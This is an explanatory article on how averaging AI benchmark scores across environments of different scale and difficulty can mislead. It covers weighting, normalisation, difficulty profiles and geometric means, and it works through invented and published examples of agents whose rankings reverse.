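# Averaging AI benchmark results across environments of different scale and difficulty

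## What a benchmark score is and what an average of scores assumes

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for running a system on each task and scoring what it does. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and regulators use the scores to compare systems or judge what a system can do. A benchmark may have twenty tasks or several thousand, so most readers see only an average. That average can mislead when the tasks differ in how they are scored and how hard they are. A system that solves a few very hard tasks can have the same average as one that solves many easy tasks, so the average alone doesn't show which kind of task a system solved.

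### Agents, environments and responses

In SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, a system receives a software repository with a known bug and has to write a patch. The patch scores 1 if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others, and 0 otherwise. In Seaquest, an Atari game, the system steers a submarine and shoots to earn points, and its score can reach the tens of thousands. Each of these is an *environment*, meaning one task or game that returns a score. A *run* is one attempt at an environment.

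An environment also includes the conditions under which a model attempts a task. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of simple video games that fixes each task's game version, starting stage, difficulty setting, legal actions and budget in advance, then varies whether the game pauses while the model answers. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that takes about 19 seconds per answer, beat a much faster model named Jev in five of six game types when the game paused. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. The seeds and goals were the same, but the paused and running versions of a game are different environments for the purpose of scoring.

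The *agent* is the whole system under test: a model, the software that connects it to the environment (called a harness), and the time or money it may spend. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed four harnesses with four core models on six benchmarks and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. The choice of harness can also have a large effect on a model's score. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), where agents play text games with hidden rules several times, Claude Opus 5 averaged 53.8 out of 100 in a coding harness that let it review earlier feedback and 36.6 in a bare setup that discarded its experience after every attempt. A score reported for Claude Opus 5 without the harness is therefore incomplete.

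A *response* is the score an agent gets in one environment. Agents rarely act identically in every run, so evaluators usually want the expected response, which is the average over many runs. For a pass/fail task, this is the probability of passing. Evaluators estimate the expected response from a limited number of runs. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gave each model ten 30-second runs of each of 20 Atari games, while Li and colleagues specified three independent trials per game.

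Before averaging over environments, an evaluator has to choose how to score repeated attempts. Li and colleagues report both the best attempt in a series and the mean over all attempts. The top human results, which they selected by peak score, reach 84.3 on the best attempt, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent. The agent scores higher on the mean, at 61.0 to the humans' 53.5.

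### The average as a weighted sum

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, writes the average in its general form:

$$\Psi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\cdot \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $M$ is the set of environments in the benchmark, $\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$ is the agent's expected response in environment $\mu$, and $p(\mu)$ is the weight of that environment. The weights sum to 1. If every weight is $1/N$, the result is the ordinary average over $N$ environments.

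Averaging with equal weights still requires someone to decide what gets an equal share. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks in six domains, averages the tasks within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement has 23, so a single human resources task carries a weight of 1/66 and a single procurement task 1/138, less than half as much. Pooling all the tasks would weight every task equally and give procurement about twice the influence of human resources. The paper's stated reason for weighting domains equally is that an agent ready for production should be competent in all of them, which is a sensible judgment about what matters.

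A paper can use both conventions. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, weights four interactive benchmarks equally in its total, however many tasks each contains. For a fifth benchmark, which it reports separately, it pools all 1,581 examples and ignores the subgroups. It also counts a missing result as zero instead of dropping the task. Dropping such tasks would give an agent a higher average for crashing on a task than for failing it.

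Some evaluators openly choose unequal weights. Li and colleagues ran pilot tests, identified five of their twenty games as especially hard, and gave those a weight of 3 each and the other fifteen a weight of 1 each. Each group makes up half the total weight, so a hard game counts for 10% of the score and an ordinary game for 3.3%.

### What a plain average takes for granted

Anyone who treats a plain average as a measure of how good an agent is assumes that a point means the same in every environment, that the benchmark's mix of environments matches the mix the reader cares about, and that a gain on a hard task is worth as much as an equal gain on an easy one. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) draws closely related distinctions for tests of general AI capability and argues that satisfying one of these conditions does nothing to establish the others.

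In a raw average, environments with larger score scales count for more. An agent that passes a SWE-bench task in 7 runs out of 10 and averages 400 points in Seaquest has a raw average of 200.35. Becoming perfect at the coding task would raise that average by 0.15, while one extra point in Seaquest would raise it by 0.5. Scales also differ among games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists standard reference scores for random play and for a professional human player, which differ by 35.3 points in Pong, 28.8 in Breakout and 69,546.4 in Private Eye. In a raw average of these three games, an improvement of 0.1% of the Private Eye range outweighs going from random to human level in both Pong and Breakout.

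The usual remedy is normalisation, or converting the scores to a common scale. Pan and colleagues divide progress in each game by a target and cap the result at 100. One point then represents 32 pixels of progress in Mario and 1,300 game points in Temple, a game of dodging obstacles. They caution, "Normalization provides a shared scale, not equal difficulty." Reynolds points out that a rise of 0.05 on a common scale from zero to one isn't necessarily the same amount of improvement in law as in mathematics. Equal weights also don't guarantee that each component has equal influence on the ranking. If every agent scores between 0.48 and 0.52 on one component and anywhere from 0 to 1 on another, the second will almost entirely determine the ranking.

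The choice of environments affects an average even when the scores are on a suitable scale. Pan and colleagues tested several agents, including StartLux 27B and Clef 27B, two models built to pick quickly from a list of actions. StartLux 27B has the higher average over the six game types, 16.62 against 16.34, although Clef 27B does better in four of them. Without Temple, the averages are 12.51 for StartLux 27B and 18.59 for Clef 27B, so the benchmark designer's decision to include that game type determines which agent ranks higher.

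Difficulty causes most of the trouble with a benchmark's mix of environments. The share of environments at each level of difficulty is the benchmark's *suite mix*. Treating this mix as a sample from a larger population doesn't correct a bias in it. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency released in February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The distinction matters in practice because, in NIST's data on 22 language models, some pairs may differ significantly in accuracy on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population. But the wider population consists of questions like those in the benchmark, so if the designers collected too many easy ones, even a careful estimate for that population will have the same bias.

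An average also assumes that success on one task can make up for failure on another. With equal weights, a loss of 0.1 on one task cancels a gain of 0.1 on any other. Reynolds illustrates the problem with invented figures for a law firm testing an AI tool that writes research memos. After review by a lawyer, 1 in 200 memos on termination clauses still contains a serious defect, compared with 18 in 200 on reasonable notice. Two of the reasonable-notice memos cite a source that nobody can find. An average lets the good record on termination clauses offset those citations, but the firm considers them unacceptable however well the tool does elsewhere.

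An evaluator might also want to give more weight to success on hard tasks. The C-test, an early test in which the subject continues a sequence of letters, did this by multiplying the share of correct answers at each difficulty $h$ by $h^e$. With $e = 0$ every level counts the same, and with $e = 1$ the answers at level 8 count eight times as much as those at level 1. Hernández-Orallo doesn't propose one correct exponent for all purposes, and holds that whether failing easy tasks or excelling at difficult ones is more relevant depends on what the evaluator is interested in. That seems right, and it means that an evaluator who uses the plain average has already chosen how much each matters.

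*Difficulty* is a number that an evaluator assigns to an environment to predict how often agents will fail there. It may not match how hard the task looks to its author.

A *difficulty profile* is an agent's average response at each level of difficulty, which Hernández-Orallo calls an agent response curve. It shows easy and hard successes separately, while the overall average combines them, so two agents can have the same overall average but very different profiles.

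### What the number is for

How much these assumptions matter depends on how the result will be used. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to settle the purpose first because it "shapes every decision that follows" (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). El Filali and Bedar (*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, 2026) blame much of the confusion about benchmarks on people treating different purposes as interchangeable.

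If the purpose is to rank agents, only the order of their scores matters. An environment that every agent passes, or that every agent fails, adds the same amount to every score, so it makes the gaps look smaller without changing the order. The ranking therefore depends on the environments where some agents succeed and others don't. It becomes less reliable when agents improve until they solve nearly everything, a state known as saturation.

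Tracking a model's progress requires a stable benchmark. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a developer who refreshes the training data and sees a model drop 20 points on a familiar test. The drop matters far more to the developer than the level of the score. To measure it, the developer needs the same environments, averaging weights and harness before and after. If a team reweights its benchmark between two versions of a model, it can't tell how much of the change in score came from the model.

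A weighted sum is best suited to choosing an agent for a known workload, provided the weights come from that workload. In Reynolds's hypothetical law firm, the defect rates after review are 0.5% for termination clauses and 9% for reasonable notice. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 4.75%. If nine requests in ten concerned termination clauses, the same tool would have an overall rate of 1.35%, though the firm would still have to consider the red line. A task that never comes up in the firm's work should get a weight of zero, however hard it is.

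Public benchmarks seldom come with such weights. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), which began with a team's need to choose a benchmark for agents that add features to software, covers 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks and 14,922 agent runs. Successful runs tended to involve changes with lower "spread" and "centrality", two of the study's measures of what a task demands. A company whose work is mostly sprawling changes to central code should probably expect results below the published average. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice about draft guidance, lists procurement among the decisions that good benchmark practice can inform, but says that such evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

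A plain average works worst for judging whether an agent can do something dangerous at all, such as carry out a serious cyberattack, because the evidence comes from the few hardest tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 200 security tasks, ten of which amount to a complete attack on a defended network. An agent that goes from failing all ten to passing all ten gains 5 percentage points, the same as an agent that passes ten more textbook exercises. Failures on easy tasks are also weak evidence that an agent is safe, since one that fails routine exercises may still manage the attack.

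Low success rates also mean something different here. An agent that completes an attack in one run out of ten has a response of 0.1 on that task, which adds little more to an average than failure does. But an attacker who can try ten times, and can recognise a success, will get at least one with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, if the attempts are independent. An evaluator looking for danger therefore wants to measure the agent's best performance rather than its typical one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that measuring this upper bound may mean adjusting the prompts over successive runs so that the model refuses less often and understands the task better. A buyer with a known workload would instead want to know how the agent behaves under the prompts the buyer's own staff will write.

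## How two agents with the same average can differ

Hernández-Orallo's note setting out the weighted sum also describes one way it can mislead. When environments differ in scale and difficulty, an agent that concentrates on a few hard environments can get the same sum as one that gets small responses in many more.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 environments, each scored between 0 and 1. A specialist scores 1.0 in 10 of them and 0 in the other 90. A dabbler scores 0.1 in all 100. Both average 0.10. If an agent needs an expected score of at least 0.5 to pass an environment, the specialist passes 10 and the dabbler passes none. If the pass mark is 0.05, the specialist still passes 10, but the dabbler passes all 100.

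The dabbler's 0.1 is ambiguous. It might finish a tenth of every task in every run, or it might finish each task in one run out of ten and score 0 in the rest. Repeated attempts would help in the second case, as they do for the attacker who can try ten times, but in the first case the dabbler would never finish a task.

Some current coding agents earn much of their score from partly completed tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 100 hard programming tasks and awarded partial credit. The four lowest-scoring models averaged between 32.2% and 40.0%, but earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. Reading the 40% average of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the four, as the share of tasks it finishes would overestimate that share at least tenfold. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of task-level results from 30 agent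 benchmarks, also found, by rescoring stored results, that an agent can pass many individual checks yet have a success rate near zero if a task counts as solved only when every check passes.

### Splitting an average by difficulty

Nothing so far depends on which ten environments the specialist solves. To bring difficulty in, suppose the evaluator has given every environment a difficulty level $h$. The weight of an environment, $p(\mu)$, is then the total weight of its level, $p(h)$, multiplied by the environment's share of that level, $p(\mu \mid h)$. Hernández-Orallo groups the terms of the average by level:

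$$\Psi(\pi) = \sum_{h} p(h)\,\Psi_h(\pi), \qquad \Psi_h(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \text{ at level } h} p(\mu \mid h)\cdot \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

Here $\Psi_h(\pi)$ is the agent's mean response at level $h$, and its values across all levels form the agent's difficulty profile. If every environment has equal weight, $p(h)$ is the share of environments at level $h$, which is the suite mix. The formula only regroups the ordinary average, so it holds however the evaluator assigned the levels. It is useful because it separates the agent's behaviour, captured by $\Psi_h$, from the benchmark designer's choice of how many tasks to include at each level, captured by $p(h)$.

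Take two invented agents, A and B, and a suite of 100 pass/fail tasks.

| Level | Tasks | A's success rate | B's success rate | Tasks A solves | Tasks B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 70% | 95% | 28 | 38 |
| Moderate | 30 | 60% | 60% | 18 | 18 |
| Hard | 20 | 50% | 20% | 10 | 4 |
| Very hard | 10 | 40% | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 60% | 60% | 60 | 60 |

A leaderboard would show A and B tied at 60%, but A fails 12 easy tasks while B fails only 2, and A solves 14 of the 30 tasks in the top two levels while B solves 4. Someone choosing an agent for routine work should probably pick B, and someone worried about what an agent can do at its best should examine A more closely.

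In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue against treating two systems like these as equivalent. They add that a score based only on the mean can't predict how either system will perform when the distribution of difficulty changes.

### How the mix can reverse a ranking

A and B show how much such a change can matter. Leave both agents as they are and build the suite from 60% easy, 20% moderate, 15% hard and 5% very hard tasks. A's average becomes

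$$0.60 \times 70 + 0.20 \times 60 + 0.15 \times 50 + 0.05 \times 40 = 63.5$$

and B's becomes 72. With 10% easy, 20% moderate, 30% hard and 40% very hard tasks, A averages 50 and B averages 27.5. B leads by 8.5 points on the easier suite and trails by 22.5 on the harder one.

Subtracting B's profile from A's shows where the reversal comes from:

$$\Psi(A) - \Psi(B) = -25\,p_{\text{easy}} + 0\,p_{\text{moderate}} + 30\,p_{\text{hard}} + 40\,p_{\text{very hard}}$$

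In the original suite, A loses 10 points to B on the easy tasks, gains 6 on the hard ones and gains 4 on the very hard ones. They tie only because of the suite's particular mix of tasks. B has the higher average whenever the share of easy tasks is more than 1.2 times the share of hard tasks plus 1.6 times the share of very hard tasks.

The same reasoning applies to any two agents. If each is ahead at some level, a benchmark with enough tasks at a level where one agent leads will rank that agent higher. If one agent is at least as good as the other at every level, no mix of levels can put it behind, because every term in the difference is zero or positive and no level can have a negative share. The mix still affects the difference in averages, which always lies between the smallest and largest differences at any single level. For A and B, it can range from 25 points in B's favour to 40 points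 in A's.

Extending the range of difficulties can reverse a ranking even if nobody reweights the existing levels. Hernández-Orallo notes that an agent can be ahead on average over difficulties 1 to 10 and behind over difficulties 1 to 20. A benchmark team that responds to saturation by adding a harder tier could therefore change the ranking of agents whose behaviour hasn't changed.

An agent that is ahead at every difficulty level is guaranteed to stay ahead on average when the share of each level changes, but only if the mixture of tasks within each level stays the same. If a new suite's hard tasks were mostly of a kind that B is good at, B's success rate on hard tasks could rise from 20% to 60% without any change in B. An evaluator can therefore rely on the guarantee only if tasks with the same difficulty label are reasonably interchangeable.

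### Why ten points can mean different amounts of progress

The mix of tasks also distorts comparisons over time. Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that people read too much into the slopes and jumps of benchmark charts. Most benchmarks measure the fraction of assorted tasks an agent completes, and the designer may have included many tasks of similar difficulty. An agent that reaches that level of difficulty will gain many points quickly, so the chart will show a leap even if the underlying improvement was modest.

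In the original suite, with its 40 easy tasks, A would gain 10 points by raising its success rate on easy tasks from 70% to 95%. B would gain 10 points by going from 20% to 70% on hard tasks, or from 0% to 100% on very hard ones. These three improvements would look identical on a chart of overall scores. The same improvement can also change the overall score by different amounts in different suites. B's rise from 20% to 70% on hard tasks is worth 10 points in the original suite, 7.5 in the easier one and 15 in the harder one.

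In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, each in two harnesses, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They defined a task's difficulty as one minus its average score over all the runs, then compared three frontier models with the other five. The frontier models' lead was small on the easiest and hardest tasks and peaked at difficulties between 0.3 and 0.7. The same upgrade will therefore look much larger on a benchmark with most of its tasks in that middle range than on one made of very easy and very hard tasks.

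Some of that pattern follows from the definition of difficulty. If eight models together average at least 0.9 on a task, three of them can't lead the other five by more than 0.16. But the problem still affects the overall score. In Shi and colleagues' data, 22.0% of tasks fall in the easiest tenth of the difficulty scale and 14.6% in the hardest tenth, so more than a third of the tasks leave little room for a difference.

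The size of one current agent's lead over another also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 256 simulated smartphone tasks: 20 easy, 73 moderate, 83 hard and 80 very hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 21.9% of the very hard tasks, and no other agent solved more than 6.2%. Because very hard tasks make up 31% of the suite, this advantage adds at least 4.9 points to Gemini's overall lead over any other agent. If they made up 5%, it would add as little as 0.8 points.

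How far this undermines rankings is debatable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay that builds on Lizka's, accepts that the sizes of gaps and gains are unreliable but holds that the rankings are still roughly right. On this view, a higher score is at least some evidence of being better at the underlying skill. That is reasonable if there is one underlying skill and each benchmark only stretches or squeezes its scale. It doesn't work for A and B, because neither is better overall until someone decides how many tasks of each difficulty to count.

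Lizka is more doubtful about order too, and cites FrontierMath, a tiered set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In the essay's rough figures for two Gemini 3 models, one solves about 40% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 20% of those in the much harder Tier 4, while the other solves about 60% and 5%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current set has 295 problems in the lower tiers and 43 in Tier 4. With that mix, the first model would average about 37% and the second about 53%. The order would reverse only if Tier 4 made up more than 57% of the set, and it currently makes up 13%. So a ranking can hold in practice even when each model does better on different tiers. The essay's figures also predate June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, so they are better as an illustration than as a measure of how the two models compare.

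### Real agents with close averages

*MLE-Bench*, by Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), provides a clearer example. It turns 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle into a benchmark for agents. An agent's score is the percentage of attempts that would have earned a medal. According to *When Agents Train Algorithms*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI sorted the competitions into three tiers of complexity by how long an experienced person would need to code a solution: under two hours for low, two to ten for medium and more than ten for high. The low tier has 22 competitions, and the published percentages imply 38 in the medium tier and 15 in the high tier.

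Two agents from 2025, R&D-Agent and Neo, have nearly the same overall score on the public leaderboard. R&D-Agent used GPT-5, while Neo's underlying model is undisclosed.

| Tier | Competitions | R&D-Agent | Neo | Average medals, R&D-Agent | Average medals, Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | 68.2% | 48.5% | 15.0 | 10.7 |
| Medium | 38 | 21.1% | 29.8% | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| High | 15 | 22.2% | 24.4% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
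| All | 75 | 35.1% | 34.2% | 26.3 | 25.7 |

The overall gap of 0.9 points is smaller than its standard error, so the two agents are effectively tied on average. The gap is more than six times its standard error in the low tier and about three times in the medium tier, but in the high tier it is small enough to be noise.

The maintainers offer the low tier as a "lite" version for people who can't afford the full benchmark. R&D-Agent leads by almost 20 points on that version, but Neo leads by 28.3% to 21.4% on the other 53 competitions, which is the same kind of reversal as with A and B.

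The difference in profile between Neo and R&D-Agent comes down to about four of the 22 low-tier competitions and three of the 38 medium-tier ones, so a different selection of competitions could plausibly remove it. The standard errors don't account for this, because they describe how much the results vary when the same agents repeat the same competitions. The maintainers also list known defects in five of the low-tier competitions, including one that leaks the answer. Neo had 36 hours per competition, while R&D-Agent had 12. The comparison is still legitimate because the time budget is part of the agent, but it can't show whether Neo's design or its extra time accounts for the medium-tier results.

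Two stronger agents on the same leaderboard, both from February 2026, show how easily agents can lead in different tiers by chance. LoongFlow scored 62.7% overall and MLEvolve 61.3%. MLEvolve led by 0.7 of a competition in the low tier and 0.3 in the high tier, while LoongFlow led by 2 competitions in the medium tier. These differences are too small to conclude that the two agents have different profiles.

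Two results from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, suggest another crossing. METR estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%, and an 80% horizon defined in the same way. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a post from December 2025, gives METR's estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a longer estimated 80% horizon, at 32 minutes, but a shorter 50% horizon, at 2 hours 42 minutes. METR attributes this to Claude doing relatively better on long tasks, so that its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. That would make GPT-5.1-Codex-Max more reliable on short tasks and Claude stronger on long ones. The evidence is thin, because the range for Claude's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49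 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes and overlaps most of the range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR acknowledges that it has too few long tasks.

Four newer models nearly tie on one benchmark but differ widely on another. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all score between 71.4% and 72.3%. On 100 tasks that Vrdoljak and colleagues selected for being hard for frontier models, Claude scores 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, Gemini 40.0% and DeepSeek between 32% and 34%. Claude's lead over GPT-6 Astra isn't statistically significant, but both are far ahead of the other two. These results would be expected if the models were similar on tasks of ordinary difficulty and far apart on harder ones. But difficulty may not fully explain the gap, because DeepSWE scores each task pass/fail and gives every model the same single tool,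 while Vrdoljak and colleagues award partial credit and let each model use the tools its developer designed for it.

Models with similar averages often disagree about individual questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even models with more than 60% accuracy give different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and to 17% to 32% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But two models that each got 80% of the answers right would disagree on at least 32% of the questions if their mistakes were unrelated. Such figures show that the models fail on different questions, without showing that one model fails on easier questions than the other.

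Two runs of the same model can have the same average but solve different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems, one through the web app and one through Epoch AI's own software. Each run solved six problems, with four in common, so together they solved eight. Anyone comparing two agents on a small set of hard tasks should expect differences of this size from chance and setup alone.

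Large reversals in rank seem to be less common than is mathematically possible. Shi and colleagues found that models usually rank in a similar order from one benchmark to the next, and that a single shared factor explains most of the variation in scores. But their eight models range from Claude Opus 4.6 down to GPT-5-nano, and agents that far apart tend to keep their order on almost any mix of environments. Agents with similar overall scores can change places more easily.

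The overall ranking may also be least dependable for the hardest tasks. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in negotiations, groups its episodes into five difficulty bins and compares the ranking in each bin with the overall ranking. The rank correlation is between 0.92 and 0.96 in the four easier bins and 0.62 in the hardest. Some of that drop could be noise, but someone choosing an agent for very hard negotiations would do better to use the results from the hardest bin than the overall ranking.

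## Putting scores on one scale and choosing an average

Agents A and B attempt only pass/fail tasks, so their success rates are already on one scale. When a suite combines game points, test accuracy and prediction error, an evaluator has to convert them to a common scale before averaging, and two sensible conversions can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### How reference scores act as weights

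Most conversions use two reference scores for each environment, a floor $L_t$ that becomes 0 and a ceiling $U_t$ that becomes 1:

$$z_t = \frac{s_t - L_t}{U_t - L_t}$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's raw score in environment $t$, and $z_t$ is the converted score. If an evaluator averages the converted scores over $N$ environments, agent X leads agent Y by

$$\bar{z}(X) - \bar{z}(Y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{s_t(X) - s_t(Y)}{U_t - L_t}$$

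Each raw point counts in inverse proportion to the range $U_t - L_t$, so moving a ceiling further from its floor makes that environment matter less. Choosing the reference scores therefore means choosing weights, even if the evaluator then gives every environment an equal share.

*Min-max scaling* uses the lowest and highest scores as the floor and ceiling. These can be the lowest and highest possible scores, but many games have no practical maximum, or one so high that every agent's scaled score is close to 0. The alternative is to use the lowest and highest scores among the tested agents, but then the result depends on which agents are included.

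In their comparison of harnesses, Zhang and colleagues divide each harness's score on a benchmark by the best score that any harness in the study achieved there with the same model. With this method, adding a harness can reverse the order of two others, even if the new one comes last. In an invented example, harness P scores 0.5 and 0.3 on two benchmarks, and harness Q scores 0.4 on both. The best scores are 0.5 and 0.4, so P averages 0.875 and Q averages 0.9. Adding harness R, which scores 0.1 and 0.8, doubles the best score on the second benchmark and changes the averages to 0.69 for P, 0.65 for Q and 0.60 for R.

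Fixed reference scores avoid that problem. *Human-normalised* scoring uses the score of an agent that acts at random as the floor (0) and a human's score as the ceiling (1). However, the gap between random and human play varies widely across games. With the standard Atari references, an extra 400 points adds 13.9 to an agent's converted score in Breakout and 0.006 in Private Eye, so Breakout can easily dominate a human-normalised average of the two games, just as Private Eye dominates an average of their raw scores. The result also depends on which human set the reference. If a better player had doubled the human lead over random play in Breakout, every agent's converted score there would be half as large.

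An evaluator without human scores can measure improvement over a baseline system instead. Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, gave coding agents seven machine-learning problems to solve on a single graphics card. Each problem comes with a simple baseline program, and an agent's overall score is its average relative improvement over the baseline's results. With $b_t$ as the baseline score, the improvement is

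$$\frac{s_t - b_t}{b_t} \text{ if higher is better,} \qquad \frac{b_t - s_t}{b_t} \text{ if lower is better.}$$

The baseline labels 34.3% of images correctly in one task and 80.6% of forest plots in another. A perfect agent would improve on it by 192% in the image task and by 24% in the forest task. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 2.35 times as much relative improvement in the image task because the baseline is lower there.

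The size of an improvement also depends on the metric. Halving the baseline's errors in the forest task raises accuracy from 80.6% to 90.3%, which counts as a 12% improvement. The same change would count as 50% if the task reported error rate. When lower scores are better, gains over the baseline can't exceed 100%, but losses can. A perfect forecast scores 100%, while one with three times the baseline's error scores −200%, which cancels two perfect results in the average.

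### How the reference can decide the winner

Suppose agent X scores 10 and 40 on two tests, and agent Y scores 20 on both. Dividing by X's scores gives Y 2 and 0.5, an average of 1.25, while X averages 1. Dividing by Y's scores gives X 0.5 and 2, also an average of 1.25, while Y averages 1. In both cases, the agent that isn't the reference averages 25% higher.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, dealt with this problem in computer benchmarks and recommended the geometric mean for normalised results. The geometric mean multiplies the $N$ scores and takes the $N$th root:

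$$G(s) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{N} s_t\right)^{1/N}$$

The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, so X and Y tie whichever of them is the reference. They also tie under any other reference, because dividing every agent's scores by the same numbers $b_t$ divides every geometric mean by $G(b)$ and so keeps the ratios between the means the same.

A result that doesn't depend on the reference can still be the wrong one to use. If the four numbers were running times in seconds, X would need 50 seconds to finish both programs and Y would need 40. Someone who has to run each program once should prefer Y, even though the geometric means are equal. The geometric mean counts halving the time on a short program the same as halving it on a long one, which makes sense if the programs are samples of a broader workload but not if they are the whole workload.

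The cancellation also works only for division. In human-normalised scoring, changing the human's score does not change the ranking by geometric mean, but changing the random agent's score can. An agent that does worse than random play has a negative converted score, so the geometric mean may be undefined.

Zeros cause the most trouble in practice, because a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. An agent that is perfect in seven environments and scores zero in the eighth ranks below one that scores 0.01 in all eight. A common fix is to add a small constant to every score, but the choice of constant can then decide the ranking. With a constant of 0.01, the agent with seven perfect scores has a geometric mean of 0.57, ahead of an agent that scores 0.5 everywhere, which has 0.51. With a constant of 0.0001, the order reverses, and the means are 0.32 and 0.50.

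This severity can be useful in a milder form. Zhang and colleagues take the ordinary mean of each harness's relative scores over benchmarks, then the geometric mean over models, to penalise a harness that works badly with one of them. A harness with relative scores of 90, 90 and 30 for three models gets 62.4, whereas one with 70 for each gets 70. An ordinary mean would give both 70. In their study, the harness OpenCode has a stable lead on this index, but the middle ranks depend on which models and benchmarks the index includes.

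### Caps and pass marks

Capping replaces any converted score above 1 with 1. This prevents one very high score from dominating the average, but it also treats an agent with a converted score of 1 the same as one with a score of 40. An environment where most agents reach the cap does little to distinguish them.

Capping is defensible where extra points have no value. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) uses a related metric, the optimality gap, which measures how far results fall short of a threshold, on the assumption that improvements beyond it aren't important. That assumption is reasonable for a system that only has to meet a specification, but poor when the goal is to find out how far an agent's abilities extend.

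A *pass mark* discards more information. Hernández-Orallo applies it to the expected response:

$$\mathbb{A}^{[\varepsilon]}(\pi,\mu) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)] \geq 1 - \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent $\pi$ passes environment $\mu$ if its expected response, meaning its average score over many runs, reaches $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance the evaluator chooses. This can give a different result from marking each run separately. With a pass mark of 0.5, an agent that scores 0.9 in half its runs and 0.3 in the rest has an expected response of 0.6 and passes, although only half its runs would pass. An agent that scores 0.55 in 60% of its runs and 0 in the rest has an expected response of 0.33 and fails, although most of its runs would pass.

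The exact mark matters a great deal in a fixed benchmark, since the dabbler passes everything at 0.05 and nothing at 0.5. Hernández-Orallo considers it unimportant and suggests that 0.5 could be used for everything, because for any environment one can construct another with its responses rescaled. That argument works when one is free to define new environments, which a fixed benchmark doesn't allow.

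Pass marks also magnify the effect of luck when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds in 40% of runs should fail a task with a pass mark of 0.5. If the evaluator runs it only three times, it will succeed at least twice, and so appear to pass, about 35% of the time.

### What each average leaves out

After converting the scores, the evaluator has to choose an average. The *median* is the middle score, or the midpoint of the middle two. The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

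Two more invented agents run in eight environments, where a score of 1 is human level. The "spike" agent scores 40 in one environment and 0.2 in the other seven, while the "steady" agent scores 0.9 in all eight. The table also shows each summary for A and B on their original suite of 100 tasks, using the success rate on each task as its score.

| Summary | Spike | Steady | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
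| Mean | 5.18 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Mean after capping at 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Share of environments passed, mark 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Share of environments passed, mark 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 |

The spike agent's mean score is five times human level, far above the steady agent's, but about 97% of its total comes from one environment, and it is well below human level in the others. Every other summary in the table puts the steady agent ahead, but each leaves out or shrinks the spike agent's extraordinary result in that one environment.

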